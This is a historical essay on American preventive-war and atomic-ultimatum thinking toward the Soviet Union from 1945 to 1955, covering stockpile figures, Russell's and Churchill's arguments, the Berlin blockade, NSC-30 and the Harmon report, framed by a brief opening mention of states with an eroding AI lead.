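# American preventive war thinking, 1945 to 1955, and its lessons for a state with an eroding AI lead

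## Preventive war and the American atomic lead

In a preventive war, a state that is not under attack starts the fighting because it expects its enemy to be stronger later. Between 1945 and 1955, some American officials, officers and strategists argued for starting such a war against the Soviet Union, or threatening to, before the Soviets could match the United States in atomic weapons. Harry Truman, president until January 1953, and his successor Dwight Eisenhower both refused. A state that leads in artificial intelligence today and expects its rivals to catch up faces a similar decision.

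*Historical Trends on Preemption* (2008), a University of Maryland study for the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment, reports that some Poles and Frenchmen considered a preventive war against Hitler. The case for attacking early was that Germany was not yet ready to fight.

A preemptive attack is a first strike by a state that believes its enemy is about to attack or has already launched an attack. It would have been preemption, for example, if American intelligence had found Soviet crews loading atomic bombs for a raid on New York and American bombers had hit the airfield first.

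An atomic ultimatum threatens a country with atomic attack unless it meets a demand by a set date. For example, Washington might have told Moscow to open its nuclear plants to inspectors by 1 January or face bombing. An ultimatum looks milder than an attack because it leaves the other side a way out, but the government that issues it has to be ready to carry out the threat or back down in public.

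People disagree about how to distinguish preemption from preventive war. When American forces invaded Iraq in 2003, President George W. Bush called it preemption and his critics called it preventive war. Most writers distinguish the two by timing, but *Historical Trends on Preemption* also describes a test based on which side wants war. In a preemptive crisis, neither side necessarily prefers war to peace, but each would rather start a war than let the other start it. In a preventive war, only one side wants to fight now, and the other wants more time. The years after 1945 fit this description of preventive war well, because the Soviet Union had few or no atomic bombs and therefore had good reason to wait.

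The terms "preemptive" and "preventive" also carry a moral judgement. Few people blame a state for preempting an attack that was coming anyway, whereas preventive war means choosing war while peace is still available. Leaders who assume the worst can persuade themselves that a preventive war is preemptive, since a war that seems certain within ten years may feel as unavoidable as one that seems certain tomorrow.

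### Why a declining lead tempts its owner

A shrinking advantage gives a leader a reason to start a war only if he believes that war will probably come eventually. He then compares war now with war later, rather than with peace, and every year of waiting makes the later war harder to win and more destructive at home. The rising state can promise restraint, but nothing will hold it to that promise once it is strong, so the promise is worth little. Strategists call this kind of advantage a wasting asset because it loses value with time.

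The case for preventive war assumes that war will come later anyway, a forecast nobody can check. It also requires that the early war be winnable with bearable losses, which depends on the size of the American lead. *Historical Trends on Preemption* points out that where weapons and geography favour the defender, the attacker suffers extra casualties, and only a very large superiority makes up for them.

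### The lead outlasted the monopoly

Accounts of the period tend to place the American opportunity for preventive war in the four years when only the United States had atomic bombs. *Historical Trends on Preemption* does so when it describes the case that the philosopher Bertrand Russell and Winston Churchill made for preventive war. The monopoly ended on 29 August 1949, when the Soviet Union exploded a 22-kiloton bomb in Kazakhstan, according to Nuclear Weapon Archive's *The Soviet Nuclear Weapons Program* (1997). But American nuclear superiority was still very large in 1955, and much of the serious argument about preventive war came after the Soviet test.

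The American figures below come from the Department of Energy's *Declassification of Certain Characteristics of the United States Nuclear Weapon Stockpile* (1994). The Soviet estimates and a second American series come from CNDP India's *Global Nuclear Stockpiles, 1945-2009*, which apparently reprints work by analysts at the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group. A megaton is the explosive energy of a million tons of TNT.

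| Year | American warheads, official count at mid-year | American warheads, year-end | Soviet warheads, year-end estimate | Total American yield in megatons, official count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 6 | 0 | 0.04 |
| 1946 | 9 | 11 | 0 | 0.18 |
| 1947 | 13 | 32 | 0 | 0.26 |
| 1948 | 50 | 110 | 0 | 1.25 |
| 1949 | 170 | 235 | 1 | 4.2 |
| 1950 | 299 | 369 | 5 | 9.5 |
| 1951 | 438 | 640 | 25 | 35 |
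| 1952 | 841 | 1,005 | 50 | 50 |
| 1953 | 1,169 | 1,436 | 120 | 73 |
| 1954 | 1,703 | 2,063 | 150 | 339 |
| 1955 | 2,422 | 3,057 | 200 | 2,880 |

The two American columns almost certainly describe the same stockpile at different dates. The official count follows the fiscal year, which then ended on 30 June. Every year-end figure from CNDP India is halfway between two successive official counts (110, for instance, is the midpoint of 50 and 170), so the compilers seem to have averaged them. The year-end column is fairer to compare with the Soviet estimates.

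On that basis the American lead was about 74 to 1 at the end of 1950, fell to 12 to 1 by 1953, and then rose to about 15 to 1 in 1955. The gap in absolute numbers widened every year. *Nuclear Warhead Stockpiles*, a table on the Atomic Archive website, lists some 31,000 American warheads to 6,000 Soviet ones as late as 1965. America was losing the ability to fight an atomic war without suffering atomic attack in return, so it is a little misleading to say that it was losing its lead in these years.

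The Soviet column is much less reliable than the American one. The Soviet government published almost nothing about its forces, and Norris and Cochran (1997), in *US-USSR/Russian Strategic Offensive Nuclear Forces, 1945-1996*, call their own Soviet data "more tentative" and warn that American agencies disagreed among themselves. Kristensen and Norris (2013), in *Global nuclear weapons inventories, 1945–2013*, still found that Russia had released very little about the size of its stockpile. Johnston (2007), in *Nuclear Stockpiles*, lists several competing Soviet series, some of which analysts reconstructed by reading values off graphs that Defense Department officials had shown in public. The Soviet numbers after 1950 are suspiciously round, as one would expect from such estimates.

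Drawing on Soviet archives, the historian David Holloway reports in *Nuclear Weapons and the Escalation of the Cold War, 1945-1962* that the Soviet Union had enough plutonium for its second bomb only on 1 November 1949, and for its third on 28 December. It had used its first in the August test. The table's figure of one warhead for 1949 is therefore about right, give or take a bomb. The error could be far larger for the mid-1950s, but even if the Soviet Union had twice as many warheads in 1955 as the table shows, the United States still led by more than seven to one.

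These estimates were also made with hindsight. Officials at the time had only forecasts, and the Soviet test of August 1949 came several years earlier than the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) had thought probable.

### From warheads to a striking force

The early American position was weaker than a count of warheads suggests. According to *In Search of Superiority* (Njolstad, 1994), the whole stockpile in 1948 consisted of one clumsy model, the Mark 3, and a crew of 39 men needed more than two days to assemble a single bomb. The Atomic Energy Commission, a civilian agency, held the bombs instead of the armed forces and would release them only on the president's order. Until the Korean War began in June 1950, an atomic offensive would have meant flying all the parts to forward bases and assembling the weapons there. Truman also refused to tell his military planners exactly how many bombs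 existed, so several war plans named far more targets than the stockpile could cover.

Aircraft that could carry an atomic bomb were also scarce, because ordinary heavy bombers had to be modified first. Norris and Cochran count 23 such aircraft at the end of 1946, all of them B-29s, and 60 on 1 December 1948, including B-50s and B-36s. The count then roughly doubled in six weeks, to 121 by the middle of January 1949, near the end of the American monopoly. It reached 225 a year later and 264 by July 1950. Holloway notes that none of the B-29s Truman sent to Europe during the Berlin crisis of July 1948 could carry an atomic bomb.

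Most of these aircraft also needed bases abroad, because the B-29 and the B-50 lacked the range to attack the Soviet interior from the United States and fly home. The most important bases in the plans were in Britain. To strike first, an American president would have needed allied governments to let him use their airfields, or at least not to stop him, and their countries were much closer to the Soviet army than the United States was. Only the B-36 could avoid the need for foreign bases, and at the start of 1950 just 34 of them could carry atomic bombs.

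The planners also did not know their targets well. The Soviet Union was a closed country, and the Americans had few recent photographs of its interior. Moscow took most trouble to hide the places that mattered most to a preventive attack. In April 1946 the Soviet authorities turned Sarov, a town of 3,000 people some 400 kilometres east of Moscow, into their main bomb laboratory. According to Nuclear Weapon Archive, the town was then left off maps for more than 45 years. A raid meant to keep the Soviet Union from becoming an atomic power would have had to find and destroy places like Sarov. Bombing the big cities, which were easy to find, might have killed enormous numbers of people and left the bomb programme intact.

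Holloway concludes that neither American nor Soviet planners in the first five years after the war thought the bomb could win a world war by itself. The United States had little with which to carry out a preventive attack while the Soviet Union had no bombs, and by the time it had a suitable force, the Soviet Union had begun to build an arsenal.

That force grew quickly after 1950. Bombs became smaller and more varied, and by 1952 the stockpile included light models for tactical aircraft and a 200-kiloton weapon for the heavy bombers. At the end of 1953 the B-50 wings began replacing their aircraft with the B-47 jet, of which the Air Force eventually accepted more than 2,000. The first B-52, with true intercontinental range, arrived in June 1955. Norris and Cochran's table of Soviet long-range bombers begins only in 1956, with 40 aircraft. Even in 1955, then, the Soviet Union had few means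 of reaching American cities, though it could reach London or Paris with shorter-range aircraft.

### The hydrogen bomb

Between 1952 and 1955, a new kind of nuclear weapon emerged. The bombs of the 1940s drew their energy from fission, the splitting of heavy atoms. A thermonuclear, or hydrogen, bomb uses a fission bomb to ignite a second fuel, whose light atoms fuse. Its power has no limit comparable to that of a fission bomb.

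The United States tested the principle on 1 November 1952 in a shot code-named Mike, which yielded about 10 megatons. In the spring of 1954 it exploded a 15-megaton device, more than a thousand times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb.

Soviet progress was slower than it appeared at the time. The second Soviet test, of 38 kilotons, came on 24 September 1951, more than two years after the first in August 1949. Nuclear Weapon Archive attributes the delay to the rush for the first bomb, which had left behind an inefficient and dangerous production system. On 12 August 1953 the Soviet Union tested a device that used fusion, with a fission core wrapped in alternating layers of fusion fuel and uranium. It yielded 400 kilotons, most of that from fission, and the layered design could not in practice reach a megaton. The physicist Herbert York later showed that the device was not a superbomb, which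 *Soviet Thermonuclear Development* considers important for judging the arms race of the 1950s correctly. The first true Soviet superbomb was a two-stage bomb of 1.6 megatons, dropped from an aircraft on 22 November 1955. The Soviet Union was therefore three years behind the United States in hydrogen bombs, compared with four in atomic bombs.

The last column of the table shows the effect on the American arsenal. Between 1953 and 1955 the number of warheads doubled, while their combined yield rose about fortyfold. The average warhead went from roughly 60 kilotons to more than a megaton.

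The hydrogen bomb gave the United States a second lead for a year or two, but it also made having more bombs less of an advantage. In March 1954 Churchill, by then prime minister again, wrote to Eisenhower that he had heard four or five of the newest bombs would wipe out several million people in London. A country facing such weapons has to stop nearly all of the enemy's bombers, even if it has fifteen times as many warheads.

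### Who planned and who decided

Several American bodies recur in the argument over preventive war. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, advised the president and drew up the war plans. Strategic Air Command (SAC), created in March 1946, was the Air Force command that would have dropped most of the bombs. The State Department's Policy Planning Staff worked on long-range foreign policy. Its first director, the diplomat George Kennan, believed that Stalin was much less of a gambler than Hitler, and anyone who agreed with him had less reason to think a later war inevitable.

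The National Security Council (NSC), the president's committee for foreign and defence policy, brought together military and diplomatic views. Its numbered papers became policy once the president approved them. NSC-30, of September 1948, was the most important of them in the 1940s for the use of the bomb. It told the armed forces to be ready to use atomic weapons promptly in a war and to plan accordingly, but it left the decision to the president alone and advised against announcing in advance what he would decide. According to Njolstad, Truman never specified when he would order an atomic attack, though the general impression was that he would do so only in response to a massive Soviet assault on the United States or its main allies.

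A general who wanted a preventive war could plan and argue for one, but he could not start it without persuading the president. He also had to overcome Americans' mixed view of the atomic bomb. *Strategy for an Atomic Stalemate* (Freedman and Michaels, 2019) finds that by 1949 Americans valued the bomb as a cheap and effective instrument that nobody else had, but also saw it as a weapon for aggressors, best suited to unprovoked surprise attacks, which ran against American constitutional and military practice.

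## Ultimatum proposals before the Soviet bomb, 1945–1948

On 30 October 1945, twelve weeks after Hiroshima, the Joint Chiefs endorsed a report on the atomic bomb's implications for strategy. *The Joint Chiefs of Staff and National Policy, 1945-1947* (Schnabel, 1996) lists them as Admirals Leahy and King and Generals Marshall and Arnold, who had also served as the Chiefs during the war. *Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950* (Gentile, 2000) quotes their view that the United States should use the bomb against industrial areas and cities to make an enemy give in "through terror and disintegration of national morale". That passage describes how to fight a war but not who would start it, so it proposes neither prevention nor preemption. But Gentile cites another page of the report next to a later text that justified striking first, so the Chiefs may have mentioned the idea.

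They were probably not thinking of an early war with Moscow. The Japanese scholar Keiichi Hatakeyama (畠山) finds that the Chiefs' basic policy paper of the same period did not yet assume a military confrontation with the Soviet Union. American officers worried instead about the spread of Soviet political and economic influence.

Two papers from 1945 discuss keeping the American atomic lead, but not using it while it lasted. Major General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project to build the bomb, wrote to Secretary of War Henry Stimson in April, before the first test. He said that if the United States kept its lead, its future would be "much safer" and the chances of world peace "greatly increased" (Groves, 1945, *Memorandum by General Leslie R. Groves, to Secretary of War Stimson*). In September, the air staff sent him a study of how many bombs national security required, and he replied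 that the number looked excessive (Groves and Norstad, 1945, *Atomic Bomb Production*).

### How officers wrote about striking first

By 1947 some officers were arguing for a first strike. Their reasoning dated from between the wars, when air strategists taught that no defence could stop every bomber, so it was safest to destroy the enemy's aircraft on the ground. General Orvil Anderson of the Air Force said, "If you want to prevent getting hit, hit." Gentile thinks so many advocates were cryptic because Americans liked to believe that their country never struck first.

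Anderson avoided the problem by redefining aggression. In a 1947 volume of the Strategic Bombing Survey, the official study of wartime bombing, he wrote that an enemy commits an overt act of war when it "builds a military force intended for our eventual destruction", and that destroying that force early "is defensive action and not aggression". This is preventive war, since the enemy does not have to be about to attack. The rule is also hard to limit. Every great power builds forces that could destroy its rivals, so applying the rule depends on guessing what those forces are for.

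Other officers left unclear how imminent a threat had to be to justify striking first. In the autumn of 1947 Dale Smith proposed one-way bombing missions over the Soviet Union, which would have overcome the short range of American bombers but sacrificed the aircraft and perhaps the crews. He wrote that "the best defense is the first offense in force". A year later Colonel Matthew Deichelmann wanted to "enlighten" the public so that its leaders would have the power to act against an enemy preparing to attack. His wording covers both preemption and prevention, since the preparations could be for an attack within hours or one still years away.

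Officers could be blunter in secret papers. In April 1948 Admiral Ralph Ofstie sent the Navy's General Board a memorandum that Gentile reads as strongly advocating preventive war with atomic weapons. Ofstie also hinted that he would accept a surprise attack with bacteria, but only if there was evidence that the Soviets intended to use biological weapons themselves. That condition makes the bacterial attack closer to preemption.

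The idea came closest to official policy in the evaluation of the 1946 atomic tests at Bikini, code-named Crossroads. Karl Compton, president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, led the evaluation board, whose members and advisers included Ofstie and Lieutenant General Albert Wedemeyer, the Army's director of plans. In its final report in December 1947, the board asked Americans to revise their "traditional attitudes toward what constitutes acts of aggression" and said the United States had to be ready to take the offensive "before a potential enemy can inflict significant damage upon us".

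The Joint Chiefs agreed that the president should consider this. When they sent him the report, they put brackets around the paragraphs on striking first and wrote in their covering letter that so large a change was a political decision for him to make. Secretary of Defense James Forrestal explained in a separate letter that the bracketed paragraphs concerned a law that would redefine aggression and "incipient attack" and would require the president, after consulting his cabinet, to order atomic "retaliation" to prevent or hinder an atomic attack. If "incipient attack" included building Soviet bombs, the law would have required the president to start a preventive war.

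Preventive war never became official policy. Gentile believes the idea was widespread among planners, but he quotes the strategist Bernard Brodie, who remembered it in 1959 as a live issue among "a very small but earnest minority". Brodie's description fits the evidence better, because Gentile names only a handful of officers and a single board. Still, a few members of that minority helped write a paper that the Chiefs sent to the White House.

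### The Baruch Plan

While these officers were writing, the government's public policy was international control of atomic energy. Truman and the prime ministers of Britain and Canada had called for a United Nations commission on the subject in November 1945, and the Soviet Union agreed to one in Moscow in December. A Joint Chiefs paper in State Department records called the commission's work "of vital interest" to American security but said nobody could yet spell out its military implications.

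The State Department's *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946) proposed an international Atomic Development Authority. It is usually called *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, after Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state, who chaired the committee that worked out an American policy, and David Lilienthal, who led the advisers. The report treated the American monopoly as temporary and argued that a fair judgment of the plan had to compare the American position under international control with the position "some years hence" if the country went its own way. Advocates of preventive war also expected the lead to end, but the report proposed to trade it away while it was still worth something.

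International control would have required intrusive inspections. Groves told a Senate committee that the United States should go on making bombs, at about $500 million a year, until a workable international policy existed. Such a policy, he said, needed inspectors who could go "into every man's house", according to Time's *The Atomic Age Sanctity Security*. Few governments would have welcomed that, and Stalin's was among the most secretive in the world.

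Truman's delegate, the financier Bernard Baruch, presented the American plan to the United Nations in June 1946. He kept the international authority and added guaranteed penalties for any country that broke the agreement. No permanent member of the Security Council could use its veto to escape them. The United States would keep its bombs until the controls were working.

The clause looked to some like an ultimatum because only the United States had atomic bombs in 1946. If the Soviet Union joined and inspectors then found a secret bomb programme, the majority could vote for punishment and the United States could carry it out. Moscow did have such a programme, so joining would have meant giving it up or risking an attack approved by the United Nations. But the plan set no deadline and no penalty for refusing to join, and the Soviet Union refused. Bertrand Russell wanted to add a penalty for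 refusal.

### Russell's argument

Russell, then in his seventies, was one of the best-known philosophers alive. He had opposed the First World War but supported the war against Hitler, and in 1945 he set out four conditions under which a future world government could rightly fight a country that refused to join it. Peaceful persuasion had to have failed, the war had to be winnable without complete exhaustion, the world government had to be democratic, and the war's purpose had to be to create a system in which wars were less likely.

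Russell argued for threatening Moscow because he believed that only a world government with the strongest weapons could prevent an atomic war. The main obstacle was the Soviet Union, which would not accept an authority above its own. He thought concessions would only encourage Stalin, as they had encouraged Hitler. He therefore wanted the West to form an alliance, invite the Soviets to join, and tell them, as he put it in December 1947, "if you will not join us we shall go to war with you". If the Soviet Union joined, it could remain socialist but would lose the right to arm and make war as it pleased. Russell thought it would probably give way. If it did not, he expected a war fought soon to be short, because "only one side would have atomic bombs".

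Perkins (1994), in *Bertrand Russell and Preventive War*, says that Russell's ultimatum proposal was a mild form of preventive war advocacy. He distinguishes calls for an immediate attack from calls to attack only if the Soviets reject international control. He then separates conditional calls made in the expectation that the Soviets will accept from those made in the expectation that they will refuse. In public, from 1945 to 1947, Russell made a conditional call and expected the Soviets to accept. Perkins considers this much easier to defend than calling for a war one expects to happen. He finds that Russell never called for an unconditional attack. In a letter of September 1945, Russell did write that only an American war on Russia within two years could save the world, but he added that he "should not dream of advocating" it.

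Russell became gloomier after Communists seized power in Czechoslovakia in February 1948. In March he recommended the threat again but offered "no opinion" on whether Moscow would yield. In May he wrote to Walter Marseille, an American correspondent, that "Communism must be wiped out" and that he did not think the Russians would yield without war. Perkins considers this letter the only place where Russell clearly endorsed a threat he expected to fail.

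The later article in the same journal, Blitz's *Did Russell Advocate Preventive Atomic War Against the USSR?*, rejects even the mild version of the charge, at least for Russell's public statements. Blitz argues that advocating something means making it your goal, and that Russell's goal was to prevent a war. He compares Russell to a police officer who warns a suspect that he may face the death penalty unless he confesses. The officer wants a confession, whereas a prosecutor who asks the court for death after the verdict wants an execution. As an example of real advocacy, Blitz gives a remark that others attributed to the mathematician John von Neumann, "If you say why not bomb them tomorrow, I say why not today?" That remark sets no condition Moscow could have met, whereas Russell would have been satisfied if Moscow had agreed to controls.

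Blitz is right that a threat and an attack are different policies, but the police officer is a poor comparison. An officer can make a threat and leave the rest to a court, while Russell was recommending that governments threaten a war they would then have to fight. He accepted this, telling a BBC interviewer in 1959 that "you can't threaten unless you're prepared to have your bluff called". In the same interview he said it was "entirely true" that he had advocated a preventive war, though he explained that he had meant strong pressure, with actual war if Moscow kept refusing. His proposal is most accurately called an atomic ultimatum with preventive war as the fallback, which is close to what Perkins says.

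The argument for the ultimatum also depends less on Soviet compliance than either writer allows. To take invented figures, suppose that a war in 1948 would kill five million people, that a later war with atomic bombs on both sides would kill fifty million, and that without a threat the later war is 80 per cent likely. Waiting then means forty million expected deaths. A threat that is certain to fail is a decision for preventive war and means five million deaths, so it still looks like the better choice unless the chance of the later war is below one in ten. By May 1948 Russell had lost most of his hope that Moscow would give way, but someone who accepted his premises would have had reason to attack even after losing all of it.

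This weakens a defence that Blitz takes from the ethicist R. M. Hare, who argued that it can be right to threaten what it would be wrong to do. That argument may excuse a bluff, but Russell believed that carrying out the threat would leave the world better off than waiting.

His argument depended on his belief that a later war was very likely. In April 1948 he listed six possible futures and ranked an agreement to divide the world into two zones first, ahead of an early war that America won. He thought such an agreement unlikely, but the two sides lived with something much like it for the next forty years.

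Threats might also have made agreement harder. Blitz faults Russell for never answering George Kennan, who warned in 1947 that open threats could leave Soviet leaders unable to yield even if they saw that yielding was sensible. Albert Einstein, who shared Russell's hope for world government, wanted to invite the Soviets to join and, if they refused, go ahead without them while keeping membership open to them. Russell thought this merely put off the problem, but it did not require anyone to start a war if it failed.

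The public row over Russell's views came from a talk at Westminster School in London in November 1948, during the Berlin blockade. Asked about Britain's chances in another war, he said that if "the present aggressive Russian policy" continued there were three alternatives: war before the Soviets had the bomb, war afterwards, or submission. He dismissed submission and said the choice between the other two seemed clear to him. Nigel Lawson, a pupil at the school who later became chancellor of the exchequer, remembered the talk as a call for a nuclear strike "on strictly humanitarian grounds". Russell denied within days that he had urged immediate war, and in the body of the talk he had recommended a stronger Western alliance to deter one. His words were conditional, as both Perkins and Blitz insist, but the condition was that Soviet policy stay as it was, so it is easy to see why a pupil gave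 it little weight.

In 1953 Russell denied that he had ever supported a preventive atomic war. The next year he read his letter to Marseille in print and said he had forgotten it. Perkins believes Russell had forgotten the letter but not the policy, since he had admitted in 1951 that he once hoped threats might work. Perkins also suspects that Russell later confessed to the milder position partly to draw attention away from what the letter said.

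### Churchill

Winston Churchill, who led the opposition in Parliament after losing office in July 1945, privately urged a showdown with Moscow. According to *Historical Trends on Preemption*, he and Russell both reasoned that the democracies should have attacked Hitler's Germany early, and should not repeat the mistake with Stalin while America alone had the bomb. Churchill had opposed appeasement in the 1930s, while Russell had supported it and later wrote that he had been mistaken.

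Churchill's earlier warnings about Hitler gave his advice weight, but they were not evidence that Stalin would behave like Hitler. He was also urging a risk that only the American president could decide to take, and Western Europe would have suffered first if it went wrong.

### Forecasts of the Soviet bomb

All of these proposals assumed that the Americans knew roughly how long their monopoly would last. Stanford University Press' *Chapter 1 Excerpt for Winning and Losing the Nuclear Peace* reports that Groves and Vannevar Bush, who had overseen American wartime research, thought the Soviets would need around twenty years to catch up. Counted from 1945, that meant a Soviet bomb in about 1965, some sixteen years after the real one. The excerpt calls the two men outliers, so most estimates were presumably shorter, but the CIA's was still several years too late.

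Some people predicted the Soviet bomb more accurately. In January 1947 Wedemeyer told the National War College that the Soviet Union would have atomic weapons "within a few years", in Gentile's paraphrase, and the first Soviet test came two years and seven months later. Russell, speaking in 1947, thought the American monopoly was safe for only "the next year or two". Neither forecast was precise enough to plan a war around, and nobody could have known then that they were more reliable than the forecast of the man who had built the American bomb.

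Officials had poor means of checking such guesses. On 6 August 1946, a year after Hiroshima, they were still discussing which agency should follow foreign atomic work. According to a record in the CIA's files (1946), one official argued that the research group belonged in the Central Intelligence Group, the CIA's predecessor, because the Army, the Navy and the State Department all had an interest in it.

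The American atomic bomber force stayed small until the last months of the monopoly, so the choice of when to strike would have depended on these forecasts of the Soviet bomb. An official who trusted the CIA's estimate would have thought he had years to build a better force, and one who trusted Groves would have seen no reason to think about the matter at all. On 3 September 1949, five days after the Soviet Union tested its bomb, Russell published an article warning that the Russians might soon have one and arguing that the West should use its temporary advantage to insist on world government, "even to the point of war, if necessary".

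## The Berlin blockade and the Soviet army in Europe, 1948–1949

On 24 June 1948 the Soviet Union cut the roads, railways and waterways into West Berlin, which American, British and French troops held deep inside the Soviet zone of Germany. More than two million people there faced starvation, according to the Truman Library Institute. Churchill was calling for a showdown, and this was probably the best occasion the United States had for an atomic ultimatum during its monopoly. The blockade was a grave provocation, the United States could make a simple demand (reopen the roads by a certain date), and the Soviets had no atomic bombs to answer with.

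Truman chose an airlift. On 30 June George Marshall, now secretary of state, announced that the United States would stay in Berlin and supply the city's civilians by air. A State Department *Editorial Note* records that Truman confirmed this the next day. General Lucius Clay, the American commander in Germany, proposed sending armed convoys through the blockade to test whether the Soviets would let them pass. According to Project 1947, a history website, Truman thought an airlift less risky. A convoy that met a roadblock would have had to turn back or open fire, whereas the Soviets could stop aircraft only by attacking them.

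Truman made one atomic gesture when he sent the B-29s to Europe in July. The aircraft could not carry atomic bombs, but Holloway believes they were meant to signal that the United States would defend Western Europe with atomic weapons if necessary. He finds that Truman never explicitly threatened the Soviet Union with the bomb.

### What Truman said about the bomb

On 21 July, four weeks into the blockade, the heads of the military establishment asked Truman to give them custody of the atomic stockpile. *The Most Awful Responsibility* (Wellerstein 2025) bases its account of the meeting largely on the diary of David Lilienthal, the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, who wanted to keep the bombs in civilian hands. James Forrestal, the secretary of defense, argued that divided control could cause confusion and delay in a surprise attack, and that the men who would drop the bomb needed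 to practise with it. Stuart Symington, the secretary of the Air Force, compared the bomb to goods that improve once salesmen have heard customers' complaints.

Truman replied that the bomb "isn't a military weapon" and that it was used "to wipe out women and children and unarmed people". Kenneth Royall, the secretary of the Army, complained that 98 per cent of the money for atomic energy was going into weapons, which made no sense if the country was not going to use them. Truman ended the meeting by saying this was "no time to be juggling an atom bomb around", and two days later he told his cabinet that he had turned the request down.

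Lilienthal won that argument and admired what Truman said, so he may have sharpened Truman's words in his diary. Forrestal lost, and he did not mention women and children in his own note, in the National Security Archive's *Meeting at the White House Atom Bomb Custody* (1948). He wrote only that Truman considered the use of the bomb his own responsibility and proposed to keep it. The harsher words do fit what Clark Clifford, one of Truman's closest advisers, remembered. In War and Peace in the Nuclear Age's *Interview with Clark Clifford* (1986), he said that after Nagasaki Truman hoped nobody would ever use the bomb in war again. Clifford was speaking of 1947, and he added that the Soviets had no way of knowing what Truman thought.

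Truman never gave up the option of using the bomb, though. In May 1948, after hearing about the latest atomic tests, he said that if Stalin could see one of these explosions "there wouldn't be any question about another war". In September his military leaders briefed him on a plan to store bombs in Britain, which would save ten days in an emergency. He told them he prayed he would never have to make the decision, but that nobody should doubt he would make it if necessary. The same day his budget director told Lilienthal that Forrestal was pushing Truman hard to commit to using the bomb, so far without much success.

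### A policy of not deciding

Pressure for a commitment had begun before the blockade. On 19 May Royall asked the National Security Council for a high-level decision on whether the United States would use atomic weapons in a war. The Army had been planning on the assumption that it would, but he had heard that some people were questioning this on moral grounds. He also asked who would give the order, and suggested that the Joint Chiefs might do it themselves. Presidential control was not yet obvious even to civilians. *NSC-30*, from President and the Bomb, quotes Gullion, a State Department official who thought the authority had to lie with the president, the Security Council and the Joint Chiefs together.

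In September 1948, Truman tacitly approved NSC-30, the National Security Council's *United States Policy on Atomic Warfare*. The paper gives several reasons for not deciding in advance whether the president would use atomic weapons. Nobody could foresee the circumstances of a future war, and the armed forces would plan to use the bomb with or without a ruling. A public debate would confront Americans with a moral question before they understood how much their security depended on the answer. Above all, Soviet leaders must never have "the slightest reason" to believe that the United States might hold back, because even a rumour of doubt could provoke them to attack.

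The paper also calls the bomb Western Europe's "present major counterbalance" to Soviet military power, and argues that Europeans could not recover economically without some feeling of security. George Allen, who handled public affairs at the State Department, agreed with the paper. But in *Memorandum by the Assistant Secretary of State for Public Affairs* (Allen, 1948), he warned that the public might force a reluctant president to use the bomb, because people would not accept American casualties that a shorter war could have prevented.

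NSC-30's conclusions cover what to do "in the event of hostilities", and it does not discuss starting a war. It states that the decision on when to use atomic weapons had to wait for the "evident imminence of hostilities", which leaves room for a preemptive attack but hardly for a preventive one. The policy was also a poor basis for an ultimatum, because it left open whether and when the United States would use the bomb.

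### The war the planners expected

The war plans of these years assumed that the Soviet Union would start the war. The plan in force when the blockade ended in May 1949 was TROJAN, which the Joint Chiefs had accepted for the fiscal year ending that June. *Evaluation of Effect on Soviet War Effort* (Harmon, Rice and colleagues, 1949), a secret study for the Joint Chiefs, summarises its opening. Medium bombers would fly mainly from Britain, and also from Egypt, Iceland and Okinawa, while the longer-range B-36s would fly from the United States by way of Alaska. They would attack 70 Soviet cities, beginning with the 30 that were most important and on which the Air Force already had good enough target information. Meanwhile, reconnaissance aircraft would fly over the other 40 to find out what was there.

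The plan called for dropping atomic bombs only on the Soviet Union, so it did nothing directly to stop Soviet troops once they had crossed into Western Europe. The table compares the bombing schedule with a joint British and American intelligence estimate of how fast those troops could move.

| Days after the war began | Planned American bombing | Estimated Soviet advance |
|---|---|---|
| 5–10 | Attacks on the first 30 cities under way | Rhine |
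| 14 | First 30 cities complete | |
| 15–20 | Attacks on the other 40 cities under way | Meuse and Somme |
| 25 | | Seine |
| 30 | All 70 cities complete, most of the stockpile gone | |
| 50–60 | Follow-up raids with atomic and ordinary bombs | Pyrenees, Atlantic and Mediterranean |
| 75 | | All of mainland Italy, Norway and Sweden |
| 175 | | Suez Canal |

If both schedules had held, the Soviet army would have reached the Seine before the Americans had finished their first round of bombing. But the intelligence committees that made the estimate did not allow for atomic attack, because nobody had told them when or on what scale it would come. They warned that such an attack could be expected to affect the Soviet campaigns.

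The later stages are clearest in OFFTACKLE, the emergency plan that the Joint Chiefs approved in December 1949 and kept for two years. Holloway describes a war much like the Second World War. The Western armies would be too weak to hold the continent and would fall back on Britain and North Africa, leaving the Allies roughly where they had been in 1942 and 1943. They would keep bombing the Soviet Union, turn Britain into a base for an invasion, and push outwards from North Africa. Campaigns like those of 1944 and 1945 would then decide the war. If the timing also matched, the French and the Dutch could have expected about two years of Soviet occupation, followed by another liberation fought across their countries.

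### The Harmon report

In October 1948 Forrestal asked the Joint Chiefs how the atomic offensive would affect the Soviet war effort. They gave the question to six officers, two from each service, under Lieutenant General Hubert Harmon of the Air Force. The committee reported on 12 May 1949, the day the Soviet Union lifted the blockade, so its findings could not have influenced Truman's choice of an airlift.

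The committee had to assume that every bomb would reach its target, because a separate study was examining the chances of delivery. The committee's results are therefore a best case for the attackers. The committee first hoped to estimate the damage plant by plant, but American intelligence knew too little about most Soviet factories. It instead examined seven industries with better information, including oil, steel and aircraft. It also calculated how much of the built-up area of the larger Soviet cities the bombs would wreck, assuming that most factories were where people lived.

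The area method suggested severe damage to 20 to 30 per cent of Soviet industry. The committee's final estimate, which included indirect effects such as shock and the loss of workers, was a loss of 30 to 40 per cent of industrial capacity. It did not expect the loss to be permanent. The bombs would probably knock out three quarters of oil refining, all production of high-octane aviation fuel and almost half of steelmaking. They would barely affect electric power, and repair crews could soon fix the railway lines. Of the 28 million people in the 70 cities, up to 2.7 million would die and another 4 million would be injured or otherwise harmed. Harmon and colleagues admitted that the precision of their industrial percentages was "unrealistic".

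They concluded that the offensive would not by itself make the Soviet Union surrender or critically weaken its leaders' control. Most Soviet people would see the bombing as proof that the government had been right about foreign enemies, and would fight harder. The Soviet army could still advance quickly into Western Europe at first, using fuel and equipment it already had, but shortages would slow it later. Bombing that left Stalin in control could not achieve American war aims, because the National Security Council wanted any government left in Russia after a war to be too weak to wage an aggressive war.

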